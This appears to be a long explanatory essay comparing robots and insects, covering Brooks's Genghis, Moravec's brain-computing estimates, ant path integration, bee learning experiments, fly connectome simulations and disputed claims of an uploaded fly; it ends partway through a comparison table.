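Brooks's laboratory memo *Achieving Artificial Intelligence through Building Robots* recommended building robotic insects. He submitted it to a conference, where a reviewer called it an "extended, wandering complaint" with no scientific content. Brooks recalls in a later blog post, *Peer Review*, that he put this and other bad reviews on his office door, expanded the paper and gave it a more provocative title, "Intelligence without representation". The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 1991.

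A representation here is a stored description of the world, such as the list of logical statements that Shakey planned from. Brooks thought robots could mostly do without one. According to a history of the paper, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, he wrote that the state of the world largely determines what such a robot does, so it has no choices to make. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote, "The world is its own best model." A stored description goes out of date when somebody moves a chair, but a robot that looks again will see where the chair is now.

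*Elephants Don't Play Chess* sets out Brooks's argument from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, so by these dates 87% of the history of life had passed before insects appeared. Mammals followed 250 million years ago, the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago, and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that the hardest part had taken evolution the longest, which was moving around in a changing world and sensing enough of it to survive and reproduce. He thought language, reasoning and expert knowledge were "rather simple" once animals could do that.

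Some of the dates are wrong (dinosaurs appeared roughly 100 million years later than he wrote), but correcting them would not change the argument much. The bigger problem is that nearly all of those three billion years passed before there were any animals. What evolved in that time was the chemistry of cells, which a robot builder does not have to reproduce.

It makes more sense to measure evolutionary time from the first nervous systems. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, dates worms with a few hundred neurons to more than 570 million years ago. Evolution then took about 120 million years to reach insects, much less than the 450 million it took to get from insects to people.

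The end of the timeline supports Brooks better. Early great apes evolved into people in less than 18 million years, about 3% of the time since those worms. Apes could already climb, grasp things and recognise one another, so language and mathematics may be a fairly small addition to what an ape can do. But this doesn't show that an ape's abilities are a small addition to an insect's.

Brooks also considered the opposite interpretation, that symbols might have been the key invention and evolution sped up once it had them. In that case, AI researchers could skip the insects and start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his own. This was a reasonable answer for robots in 1990, but it doesn't apply to a program that proves theorems, because such a program has no sensors or motors that its symbols must match.

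### How Genghis walked

Brooks's method, which became known as behaviour-based robotics, is to build a robot from simple links between sensing and acting, without a central model of the world. The builder starts with a complete robot that does something very easy, gets that working, and then adds a layer that does a little more, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

In *Fast, cheap, and out of control*, Kevin Kelly describes two early robots from Brooks's team, Tom and Jerry. They were toy cars with so little computing on board that the team had to use very primitive logic, which to their surprise worked better than a more elaborate program. The logic fitted on a chip with 256 gates, yet the cars could chase a moving object without hitting it. Brooks then tried to find out how simple a useful robot could be.

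The best-known result was Genghis, a six-legged robot 35 centimetres long that weighed about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to raise and lower it. Brooks (1989) described the robot's control program in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*. The program consisted of 57 small units that he added in eight stages. Each unit held a few numbers and some timers, and exchanged short messages with other units.

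Genghis took a step like this:

1. A timing unit sends a message to lift a leg. The message overrides a reflex that normally keeps that leg on the ground.
2. Another reflex detects that the leg is in the air and swings it forward.
3. A balancing unit adds up how far forward or back all six legs are. Because one leg has gone forward, the unit tells the others to move back slightly. Their feet are on the ground, so this pushes the body forward.
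4. The first reflex takes over again and puts the raised leg down.

The timing unit could lift three legs at once every 1.2 seconds, a gait that insects use. Apart from that unit and the balancing unit, each part of the program involved in basic walking dealt with only one leg. No part of the program stored the robot's position or a plan for the next step.

An override lasted only 0.08 seconds unless the unit kept repeating its message, so the older layers regained control almost at once if a later layer stopped sending messages.

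The first walking version of Genghis pitched badly on rough ground. Brooks added a layer that eased off a leg when its motor was straining, and another that corrected for steep tilts. On a test course with one obstacle five centimetres high, the first addition reduced the variation in pitch by 35%, and the two together reduced it by 47%. The last layers used heat sensors to keep Genghis still until something warm moved nearby, then shortened the backward strokes of the legs on that side, which turned it towards the warmth. It could follow a person walking slowly, although its program had no representation of a person.

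Walking was an impressive result for about eleven kilobytes of memory, but Genghis could not find food or get home, as an insect can. Brooks expected its successor, Attila, to walk for about 30 minutes and then spend four and a half hours recharging from sunlight. According to Brooks, the method led directly to the Roomba, which has a simpler job.

### How much computing is a bee's brain worth?

Moravec (1998) began his numerical estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function fairly well and robot vision programs did something similar.

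The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. That is 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons.

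Moravec called this a "risky extrapolation". It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and nobody knew whether that was true. He had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The change helped raise his estimate for the whole brain from 10 trillion instructions a second to 100 trillion.

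A honeybee has about a million neurons in a brain of roughly one cubic millimetre. Moravec's figures give three different estimates of its computing power, depending on what one scales by.

| Method | Rate | Bee's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, at the retina's rate | 10 instructions a second per neuron | 10 MIPS |
| Volume, at the human brain's rate | 67 MIPS per cubic millimetre | 67 MIPS |
| Neurons, at the human brain's rate | 1,000 instructions a second per neuron | 1,000 MIPS |

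The highest answer is a hundred times the lowest, and Moravec's own ratings of insects vary just as much. In the 1998 paper he called 1 MIPS "barely insect power", but he also matched a 100-MIPS robot with a housefly, which he said had 100,000 neurons.

All three answers for the bee could be too low. Moravec accepted that 1,000 instructions a second would probably not be enough to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons. But he also thought each neuron in an insect has its own fixed connections and job. If so, a program that imitates a bee's neurons in groups may leave out something the bee needs.

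Even so, modern chips far exceed the estimates for the bee. One core of a recent phone processor can run at about 10,000 MIPS, ten times the highest of those estimates. Nvidia rates Jetson Thor, a computer it has sold for robots since 2025, at up to about 2,000 trillion operations a second, twenty times Moravec's figure for a human brain. This comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because its operations are very low-precision arithmetic and a program rarely keeps all of its circuits busy. But if Moravec's conversion is even roughly right, something other than a lack of computing power prevents engineers from building an insect-level robot.

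### Insects by 2000, lizards by 2010

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec compared the best robots with simpler invertebrates and thought another decade of growth in computing would make reptile-like machines possible. By 2000 he was writing that personal computers had matched insect nervous systems in 1999. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that by 2010 person-sized robots, with abilities similar to a lizard's in many respects, would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He expected human-level robots by 2040.

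The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method with a larger estimate for the brain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to one of his books, he estimated that the human brain performs 10 million billion calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023. One of his charts also shows when $1,000 would buy as much computing as an insect brain performs. In *Singularity missed*, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski (2024) judged that prediction to be at least 23 years late, which puts the predicted date at about 2001.

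The dates for insects were forecasts about hardware, not about what robots would do with it, and on Moravec's scale the hardware did arrive at about that time. Moravec's forecast for 2010 is easier to check because he named particular chores. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, well before his date. But in 2026 Epoch AI assessed how well robots could take out the rubbish and still found severe limits, even in the laboratory.

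Piekniewski judged Kurzweil's chart by what machines could do. He pointed out that in 2024 the military machines that would gain most from an insect's abilities were still remotely controlled. He argued that progress was therefore more than two decades behind Kurzweil's schedule, and that even if somebody built an insect brain in 2024, human-like intelligence should not be expected before the late 2040s.

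Remote control is weaker evidence than it looks, because an army may want a person to choose the targets even when a machine could do the flying. Piekniewski's new date for human-like intelligence has even weaker support. Piekniewski moved it back by as long as insect-level machines were late, which makes sense only if machines have to match insects before they can match people.

### Marble without a cathedral

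Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, objected to forecasting intelligence from computing power. In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), he compared it to saying that all you need to build a cathedral is a lot of marble, when the builders also need a design and the skill to carry it out. Similarly, attaching a phone with the computing power of ten bees to a toy helicopter would not enable it to find flowers.

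Moravec had heard a version of this objection as a student. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was right that McCarthy underestimated the hardware problem. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. When their power began to double every year, robots started doing things researchers had failed to achieve for decades, such as driving across a country mostly unaided and mapping unfamiliar offices.

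Training has also weakened Winfield's analogy since he published it, because nobody designs a trained network's behaviour by hand. In the analogy's terms, a large enough pile of marble can now supply part of the design. But training examples are scarce for most physical jobs, so the analogy has held up better for the robots Winfield builds than for AI in general.

### Kirsh's objection, and the jump to Cog

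David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, raised a different objection to the argument from evolution. His paper *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) replied to Brooks in the same journal volume as "Intelligence without representation". Kirsh agreed that animals and people do a surprising amount without thinking. Someone doing a jigsaw, for instance, mostly needs to look at the right corner of the right piece. The player can see when a move fits, and a good move never spoils a later one.

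Kirsh doubted that adding more reflexes to an insect-like robot could give it human abilities. He thought that many ordinary activities need concepts, which let a person recognise what different things have in common and think about things that are out of sight. Somebody making tea for visitors, for example, has to know how many are coming and whether there are enough cups, even when neither the visitors nor the cups are in view.

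Concepts also help with new objects. One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans from people's desks. Kirsh argued that a grasping reflex tuned to a red streak and a shiny circle might work on a Coke can but would fail on a coffee cup. The designer would have to keep adding special cases.

He also offered language as an explanation for the speed of recent human history. People who have language can teach one another, and knowledge spreads much faster that way than through genes. So experts may have appeared soon after the first people because language is powerful, rather than because reasoning is easy. This is a good answer to Brooks's argument for the last few thousand years of his timeline, when culture changed far more than human biology did.

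Brooks had already answered some complaints of this kind in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. Nobody objects that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, he wrote, and an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. He admitted that the comparison was less fair because his own side claimed to have found the foundation of all intelligence, but he asked for the same freedom to work in small steps that symbolic AI had enjoyed.

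Brooks could also cite Toto, a robot that made maps without keeping a central description of the building. Whenever Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a small piece of its program began to represent that landmark and was linked to the pieces representing neighbouring ones. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button, and a signal spread from the destination through the links to guide the robot there. Toto showed that a behaviour-based robot could remember places, but not that one could work out how many cups to put on a tray.

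Brooks returned to the question in a 1997 paper, "From Earwigs to Humans". By then his group had moved from insect-like robots straight to a humanoid, without first building robots modelled on reptiles or other mammals. In 1993 they had begun building Cog, a humanoid upper body with arms and with cameras for eyes, which they hoped would develop human-like abilities by interacting with people, as a baby does.

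Rodney Brooks's jump from insect-like robots to the humanoid Cog made some sense by his own reasoning, because he expected most of the difficulty to be over once robots could match insects. But Genghis and its successors had matched insects only in part. Cog learned to follow movement with its eyes and to reach for objects, but it never came close to the abilities of a small child. This disappointing result was not a fair test of the evolutionary argument, because nobody had first built a robot that fully matched an insect.

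Later robots have proved neither man entirely right. Nobody managed to extend hand-built layers of reflexes to general housework, and Brooks had listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem. Models such as π0.7 work from written instructions, which are close to the kind of representation Kirsh said a household robot would need. But the knowledge that lets them grip an unfamiliar cup comes from training, not from written facts and rules.

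### A ladder or a landscape

Moravec's plan for robots assumed that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. He expected lizard-like robots with 5,000 MIPS to be followed by mouse-like robots with 100,000 MIPS, monkey-like robots with 5 million and human-like robots with 100 million. On such a scale, a machine that has not reached the insect's level must be far below the human level. Winfield rejected this assumption, writing that intelligence is not one thing that humans or animals have more or less of.

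Moravec's 1998 paper had another picture, which fits what happened much better. It imagined human abilities as a landscape that computing power slowly floods. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and moving around and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks. The water can cover the foothills while the peaks stay dry, so a machine can prove theorems long before it can walk through a wood as well as an ant. This is a version of Moravec's paradox.

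If the landscape is the better picture, an engineer can be right that no robot matches an insect, but nobody can work out from this how soon AI will match an accountant. The comparison is more useful to people who build robots. A bee shows that about a million neurons, in a brain weighing roughly a milligram, are enough to fly through clutter, find food and get home. When a robot with a much faster computer fails at these things, its builders should suspect the program, the sensors or the body before they ask for more computing power. The bee also does all of this in one body that looks after itself, so a drone that flew just as well but needed someone to change its battery every twenty minutes would not be insect-level.

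## What can an insect do, and how does its brain do it?

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on North African salt pans that have almost no landmarks. A forager sets out alone to look for dead insects and may cover up to 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*. When it finds food, it walks back to its nest in a nearly straight line. The entrance is a small hole that the ant cannot see until it is close, and the ground gets hot enough to kill an ant that searches for too long.

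The ant gets home by path integration: it keeps a running estimate of the direction and distance to the nest by adding up its own movements. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes how heavily it relies on this estimate. If an experimenter picks up an ant at a feeder and puts it down beside its nest, the ant ignores the smell of the nest and the nestmates running in and out, and hurries off in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder. The estimate resets to zero only once the ant is inside the nest. This rule almost never fails in nature, because nothing there carries an ant home.

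### A sky compass and a step counter

Path integration requires a compass and a way to measure distance. The ant's main compass is the sky. Air scatters sunlight and polarises it, so that the light waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and that direction varies across the sky in a pattern that depends on where the sun is. Detectors along the top of an insect's eye pick up the pattern, so an ant can get its bearings from a patch of blue sky even when the sun is out of sight. Ants can also use the wind and the Earth's magnetic field.

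The sun moves, which means a sky compass also needs a clock. Gkanias and Webb (2025), in *Spatiotemporal computations in the insect celestial compass*, propose how an insect could correct for this. Their simpler model assumes that the sun's direction changes by 15 degrees an hour and that it is due south at noon, as in most of the northern hemisphere. At three in the afternoon the sun should therefore be 45 degrees west of south. The insect has to find the difference between this expected direction, *a*, and the direction in which it sees the sun relative to its own body, *b*. Neurons could do so by multiplying and adding, because

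cos(*a* − *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b*.

The levels of two clock proteins in monarch butterflies rise and fall six hours apart, which is a quarter of a daily cycle, the same offset as between a sine and a cosine. Nobody has shown that insects use these proteins as a sine and cosine. The sun's direction also doesn't change at a constant rate, but a rule that assumes it does worked well enough in simulated foraging trips and migrations.

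Flying insects judge distance by how fast the scene below and beside them moves past their eyes. Desert ants mostly count steps. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues caught ants at a feeder and glued stilts to their legs. The ants walked too far on the way home, because they took the right number of steps but each step was longer. Ants with shortened legs stopped too soon. *Walking on inclines* rules out the older idea that ants measure distance by the energy they use, since ants carrying heavy food judge distance just as well. Ants also use some visual flow from the ground beneath them. Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer found in *Two distance memories in desert ants* (2018) that ants keep this measure and the step count in separate memories.

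### How a ring of neurons adds up a journey

Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 30 metres east, then 40 metres north. By Pythagoras' theorem, it is now √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres from the nest. It is 36.9 degrees east of north from the nest, so it must walk 36.9 degrees west of south to get home. This direct route is 20 metres shorter than retracing its steps.

Insects seem to do this sum in the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain. In a fruit fly, one set of neurons there forms a ring, and a patch of activity moves around it like a compass needle as the fly turns. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that the next neurons in line turn this patch into a broad, smooth wave. A wave can represent both a direction, by the position of its peak, and a length, by its height.

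*Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes a model of the bee's brain, by Thomas Stone and colleagues, that has eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart. For each stretch of the journey, a cell's activity changes by the distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the cell's direction and the direction of travel. In the example, the cells would end up with these values:

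| Cell's direction | After 30 m east | Added by 40 m north | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| North-east | 21.2 | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| East | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| South-east | 21.2 | −28.3 | −7.1 |
| South | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| South-west | −21.2 | −28.3 | −49.5 |
| West | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| North-west | −21.2 | 28.3 | 7.1 |

A neuron cannot fire a negative number of times, so a minus sign here means it fires less than it does at rest. The totals form a single wave with a height of 50 and a peak 36.9 degrees east of north, which is the right answer. Each cell only keeps its own running total and doesn't have to apply Pythagoras's theorem. This works because two waves of the same wavelength always add up to another wave of that wavelength.

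To go home, the ant needs the opposite direction, which it can get by shifting the wave halfway round the ring. According to *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, other neurons compare the direction the insect is facing with the one it wants, and their activity makes it turn left or right. A real ant would add a small amount at every step instead of waiting for the end of each straight stretch.

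Recordings from flies support the wave-shaped activity. It is less certain how an insect stores the home vector, its estimate of the direction and distance home. Researchers cooled ants that had just found food, to disturb their memory, and watched where they went. *The role of learning-walk related multisensory experience in rewiring visual circuits* reports that the results best fit a memory that stores the journey as separate amounts along several fixed directions, as the table does.

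Ants can also do arithmetic with stored vectors. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders at the ends of narrow metal channels, 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest and 45 degrees apart. The ants could see a strip of sky but no landmarks. After ten training runs, the team removed the food and opened a new channel that led from the first feeder past the place where the second had been. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on the second feeder's side. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 75. Ants that had visited only the first feeder showed no preference: eight went left and nine went right.

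An ant can find a new shortcut by subtracting one stored vector from another. Such a shortcut is therefore not proof that an animal has a map in its head, though people have often treated it as proof. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* that a small extension of the bee-brain model is enough to produce these shortcuts.

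### Learning what a place looks like

Errors in path integration build up. An ant whose compass is off by one degree will miss a nest 100 metres away by 1.7 metres, which is a long way when the target is a small hole. Ants and bees therefore also learn what places look like. Before its first foraging trip, an ant makes short loops around the nest and repeatedly turns to look back at the entrance. Bees and wasps make similar flights. Later, the insect can move so that the skyline matches what it remembers.

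These memories seem to depend on the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain that scientists understand best from work on smell. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) models a female fly in which 699 neurons relay odour signals. Many of these neurons connect to the 4,504 Kenyon cells, the main cells of the mushroom bodies, which in turn connect to only 104 output neurons. Any one odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, so two odours usually activate different sets. If something bad happens while a fly smells an odour, dopamine weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to output neurons that promote approach. The fly then avoids that odour, while its responses to other odours stay mostly the same.

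The same arrangement could store views. Each view would activate a small set of Kenyon cells, and learning would weaken their connections to an output neuron. When the ant saw the same view again, that neuron would fire very little, so a weak signal would mean a familiar view. The ant could look around and walk in the direction that gave the weakest signal. It would not need to recognise a tree or know where it was on a map.

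This is a model, but there is direct evidence that ants need their mushroom bodies to use the views they have learned. Wood ants naturally walk towards large dark shapes, and in 2020 Cornelia Buehlmann and colleagues trained some to find food off to one side of such a shape. Ants injected with salt water still headed for the food. Ants injected with anaesthetic in a mushroom body drifted back towards the shape, because the drug had removed what they had learned without affecting the instinct.

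### Strings, balls and a two-step puzzle

Bumblebees can also learn to handle objects they never meet in nature. In 2016 Sylvain Alem and colleagues put artificial flowers containing sugar water under a clear sheet, with a string attached to each. Only two of 110 untrained bees pulled a flower out. With step-by-step training that began with the flowers partly within reach, 23 of 40 bees learned to do it. About 60% of the bees that had watched a trained bee through a clear wall succeeded on their own.

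The bees probably did not understand how strings work. When the string was coiled, so that the first tugs did not move the flower, untrained bees failed. Alem and colleagues concluded that the bees had learned by association and trial and error. A bee that has watched another may be drawn to the string because it has learned to associate other bees with food, and if a tug happens to bring the flower closer, it tugs again.

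A year later, Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. Bees that watched a trained bee learned better than those that saw the ball pulled by a hidden magnet, or saw no demonstration. The trained bee had always moved the farthest of three balls, because the other two were stuck down. When all three could move, the bees that had watched it usually moved the nearest, which is hard to explain as pure copying. A bee may still have learned only that a ball in the centre goes with sugar, and then found an easy way to get one there.

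In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) gave whole colonies a box with a lid that bees could turn in either of two directions. When one bee had been taught to turn it one way, that method spread through the colony. Some bees in colonies with no trained bee also opened the box, though less skilfully, so a bee could work this out alone.

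The follow-up, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), therefore used a harder box. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach the sugar. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to the boxes for up to 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the trained demonstrators learned only after the experimenters temporarily rewarded the first step. But when 15 untrained bees each spent time with a demonstrator, five learned both steps.

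The title's claim is stronger than the evidence. No bee in three colonies found the solution, but nobody can show that none ever would. With 15 pairs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about one in eight to three in five. Association could explain this result too, because watching a demonstrator at the blue tab just before both bees get sugar might be enough to make the tab attractive.

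Giurfa (2012) argued in *Social Learning in Insects* that the important question about such feats is how insects manage them. For example, *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* describes a counting experiment in which bees flew down a four-metre tunnel to find food at the first, second, third, fourth or fifth yellow stripe. The experimenters moved the stripes every five minutes so that the bees could not rely on distance. The bees searched in clearly the right place for the first four stripes, but not for the fifth. This may require only a signal that grows a little with each stripe, rather than an idea of number.

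Explaining a bee's learning by simple processes, such as association and trial and error, makes the bee less like a person, but it is still an impressive standard for robots. An engineer who wants a machine to learn a new skill in an afternoon would be glad if those processes were enough.

### A brain the size of a poppy seed

A honeybee has about a million neurons and, by a rough estimate, a billion connections between them. Nobody has mapped a whole bee brain, but there are actual counts for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types in the brain and nerve cord of one male. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports 125 million connections. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* compares the size of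 the whole thing to a poppy seed.

Power use is harder to determine, but we can estimate it roughly from the human brain, which uses about 20 watts for 86 billion neurons and 1.4 kilograms of tissue. At the same rate per neuron, a bee's brain would use about 0.23 milliwatts and a fly's nervous system about 0.04. At the same rate per gram, the bee's one-milligram brain would use only 0.014 milliwatts. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, the robot computer mentioned earlier, can draw 130 watts, more than half a million times the higher estimate for the bee.

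### From a wiring diagram to predictions

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into thousands of very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the errors. The FlyWire project published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons. Maps that include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, followed in 2026 for one female and one male. Correcting the male's map took the equivalent of 44 years of human work.

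*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) estimates that only about 1,300 neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord in the female fly. The strongest influences on the neurons that drive a body part mostly come from sensors in the same part, so a leg is largely controlled by its own feedback loop. Brain regions involved in learning and navigation sit above these loops and adjust them. The study inferred this arrangement from the wiring and did not test it by experiment. Brooks's robot Genghis had a similar arrangement.

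In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the 2024 map into a working model. Every neuron follows the same rule. Incoming signals push the neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and if it crosses a threshold the neuron fires and resets. The strength of a connection depends only on how many synapses, or contact points, it has. Whether the connection excites or inhibits depends on the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases. The only number left for the team to choose was the effect of a single synapse.

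They tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it sticks out its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. The team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, then did the same in living flies using light. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and ten of them did. It missed four other types that also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, so the ten correct positives are much better evidence than the overall score. The wiring also mattered, since sugar activated the proboscis neuron in only one of 100 simulations when the team shuffled the connection strengths.

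Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from what it leaves out. One type of neuron, called Phantom, makes a real fly extend its proboscis but did nothing in the model. Phantom probably works by silencing a second neuron that normally inhibits a third. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. Another type seems to work by releasing a neuropeptide, a slower chemical signal that the model omits. The model also doesn't represent hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way whether the fly is starving or has just eaten, and it cannot learn because its connections never change.

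Training can fill in some of the neuron properties that the map of connections leaves out. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the mapped connections and trained the unknown properties on a visual task. The trained network's activity matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments.

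### What happens when the wiring gets a body

A brain model cannot walk without a body, so researchers have begun to connect these models to physics simulations of bodies with legs and wings. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, November 2026) describes the most thorough test so far, which ran both the female and the male connectome in such bodies without any training.

The wiring alone produced some real behaviour. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all ten runs. When something pushed on a leg joint, the leg pushed back, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests in which Muñoz Arias replaced the muscles with different motors or artificial muscles. An approaching disc set off the signal for an escape jump in the male but never in the female, whose left visual system is incomplete in the data.

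But neither simulated fly could walk or stay upright. Both tipped over with all six legs on the ground, and in flight they rolled or pitched past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. To get a fly that walked or stayed in the air, Muñoz Arias had to add controllers that people had written or trained. The connectome could send those controllers commands to turn or speed up, but it could not replace them. Possible reasons include missing chemical signals, missing electrical connections between neurons, and a simulated body that does not move quite like a real one. The number of synapses may also be a poor measure of a connection's strength.

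Minnick and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion a month earlier. They first tested 15 pathways whose function is known from experiments, and seven behaved as expected. In one that didn't, the neuron that triggers an escape jump failed to activate the jump muscle's neuron until the team added an electrical connection by hand. They then put the network in a body and had it search for the source of a smell among obstacles. It reached 95% of the sources, but only 18% when its wiring was shuffled, which suggested that its navigation depended on the fly's real wiring.

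Muñoz Arias rebuilt this simulation and found strong evidence that a hand-written rule in the original steered the fly. The rule slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, so that the fly turned towards that side. The network supplied only one number, which set the rule's strength and direction. Without the rule, the rebuilt fly did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed at one, the fly reached 23.5 of 32 sources with the real network and 22.9 with the shuffled network. The rebuild did not exactly match the original's score.

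Minnick and colleagues also had to adjust the network in their learning experiment. When it was built directly from the map, any odour activated about 68% of the Kenyon cells instead of the 5 to 10% in a living fly, so the network could hardly tell odours apart. They cut the strength of one class of connection to 15% of its original value. After that, a rule that imitates dopamine could weaken the response to one odour with little effect on the responses to others.

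### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

On 8 March 2026 the head of a start-up called Eon Systems made a much bigger claim. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, next to a display of its brain activity. The 91% appears to come from tests of Shiu's earlier brain model, which mostly examined what particular neurons do. It does not measure how often the virtual fly behaved like a real one.

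Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or dust, software activated the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model and ran it for 15 milliseconds. The software then converted the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". A body model called NeuroMechFly carried out these commands using its existing controllers for walking and grooming. The simulation left out the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that coordinate a real fly's legs. Three lines of code (if dust, groom; if sugar, eat; otherwise, walk) could have replaced the brain model and produced nearly the same video.

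An uploaded fly ought to do whatever the original fly would have done, including in situations nobody prepared it for. Eon's fly could do only a handful of things, and its brain and body came from different animals. Philip Shiu, who had become Eon's head of engineering, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to call it "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to use the word "upload" without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Andregg has answered that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, though, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and "upload" means no more than "simulation".

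More demonstrations followed the release of the male connectome in September, apparently showing fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one song and could not play others.

### The worm, with 302 neurons

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues published a deliberately absurd reply, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected the neural wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They used reinforcement learning to train an extra network between the worm's neurons and the fly's muscles, and the fly walked. So if a trained network sits between a model's brain and its legs, realistic walking is no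 evidence that the model contains the right brain. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which describes a trained controller built around the fly's own wiring.

Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* agreed with the warning but wanted better controls. Brunton's team had not tried a randomly connected network in place of the worm's network. One reviewer also pointed out that a worm wriggles rhythmically, so its neurons may have supplied a rhythm useful for walking.

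The worm is the better test of whether wiring is enough, because it has only 302 neurons and scientists have had its wiring map since 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that behaves like the animal in general, and one of the reviewers called past attempts "largely unsatisfying". When experimenters activate a neuron in a living worm and record which others respond, the responses differ from those predicted from the wiring. One reason is that worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells not directly connected to them. A company that believes it can upload a fly from its wiring could try the worm first, because it can check the simulated activity against recordings from much of the worm's nervous system at once.

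## In which abilities do robots match insects, and in which do they fall short?

Engineers can build a robot that navigates like an ant by running the insect's method on an ordinary chip, without a working copy of an insect's brain. De Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues (2022) reviewed such attempts in *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots*. They found many small robots that could do one thing, such as land, avoid obstacles or track down a smell, mostly in simplified surroundings. They knew of none that could do everything a working robot needs, including recharging itself.

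The table takes one ability at a time and allows robots of any size.

| Ability | A strong robot result | An insect | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on rough ground | A four-legged robot finished an hour-long Alpine hike at a person's pace | Cockroaches get through earthquake rubble | Robots on trails, insects in rubble |
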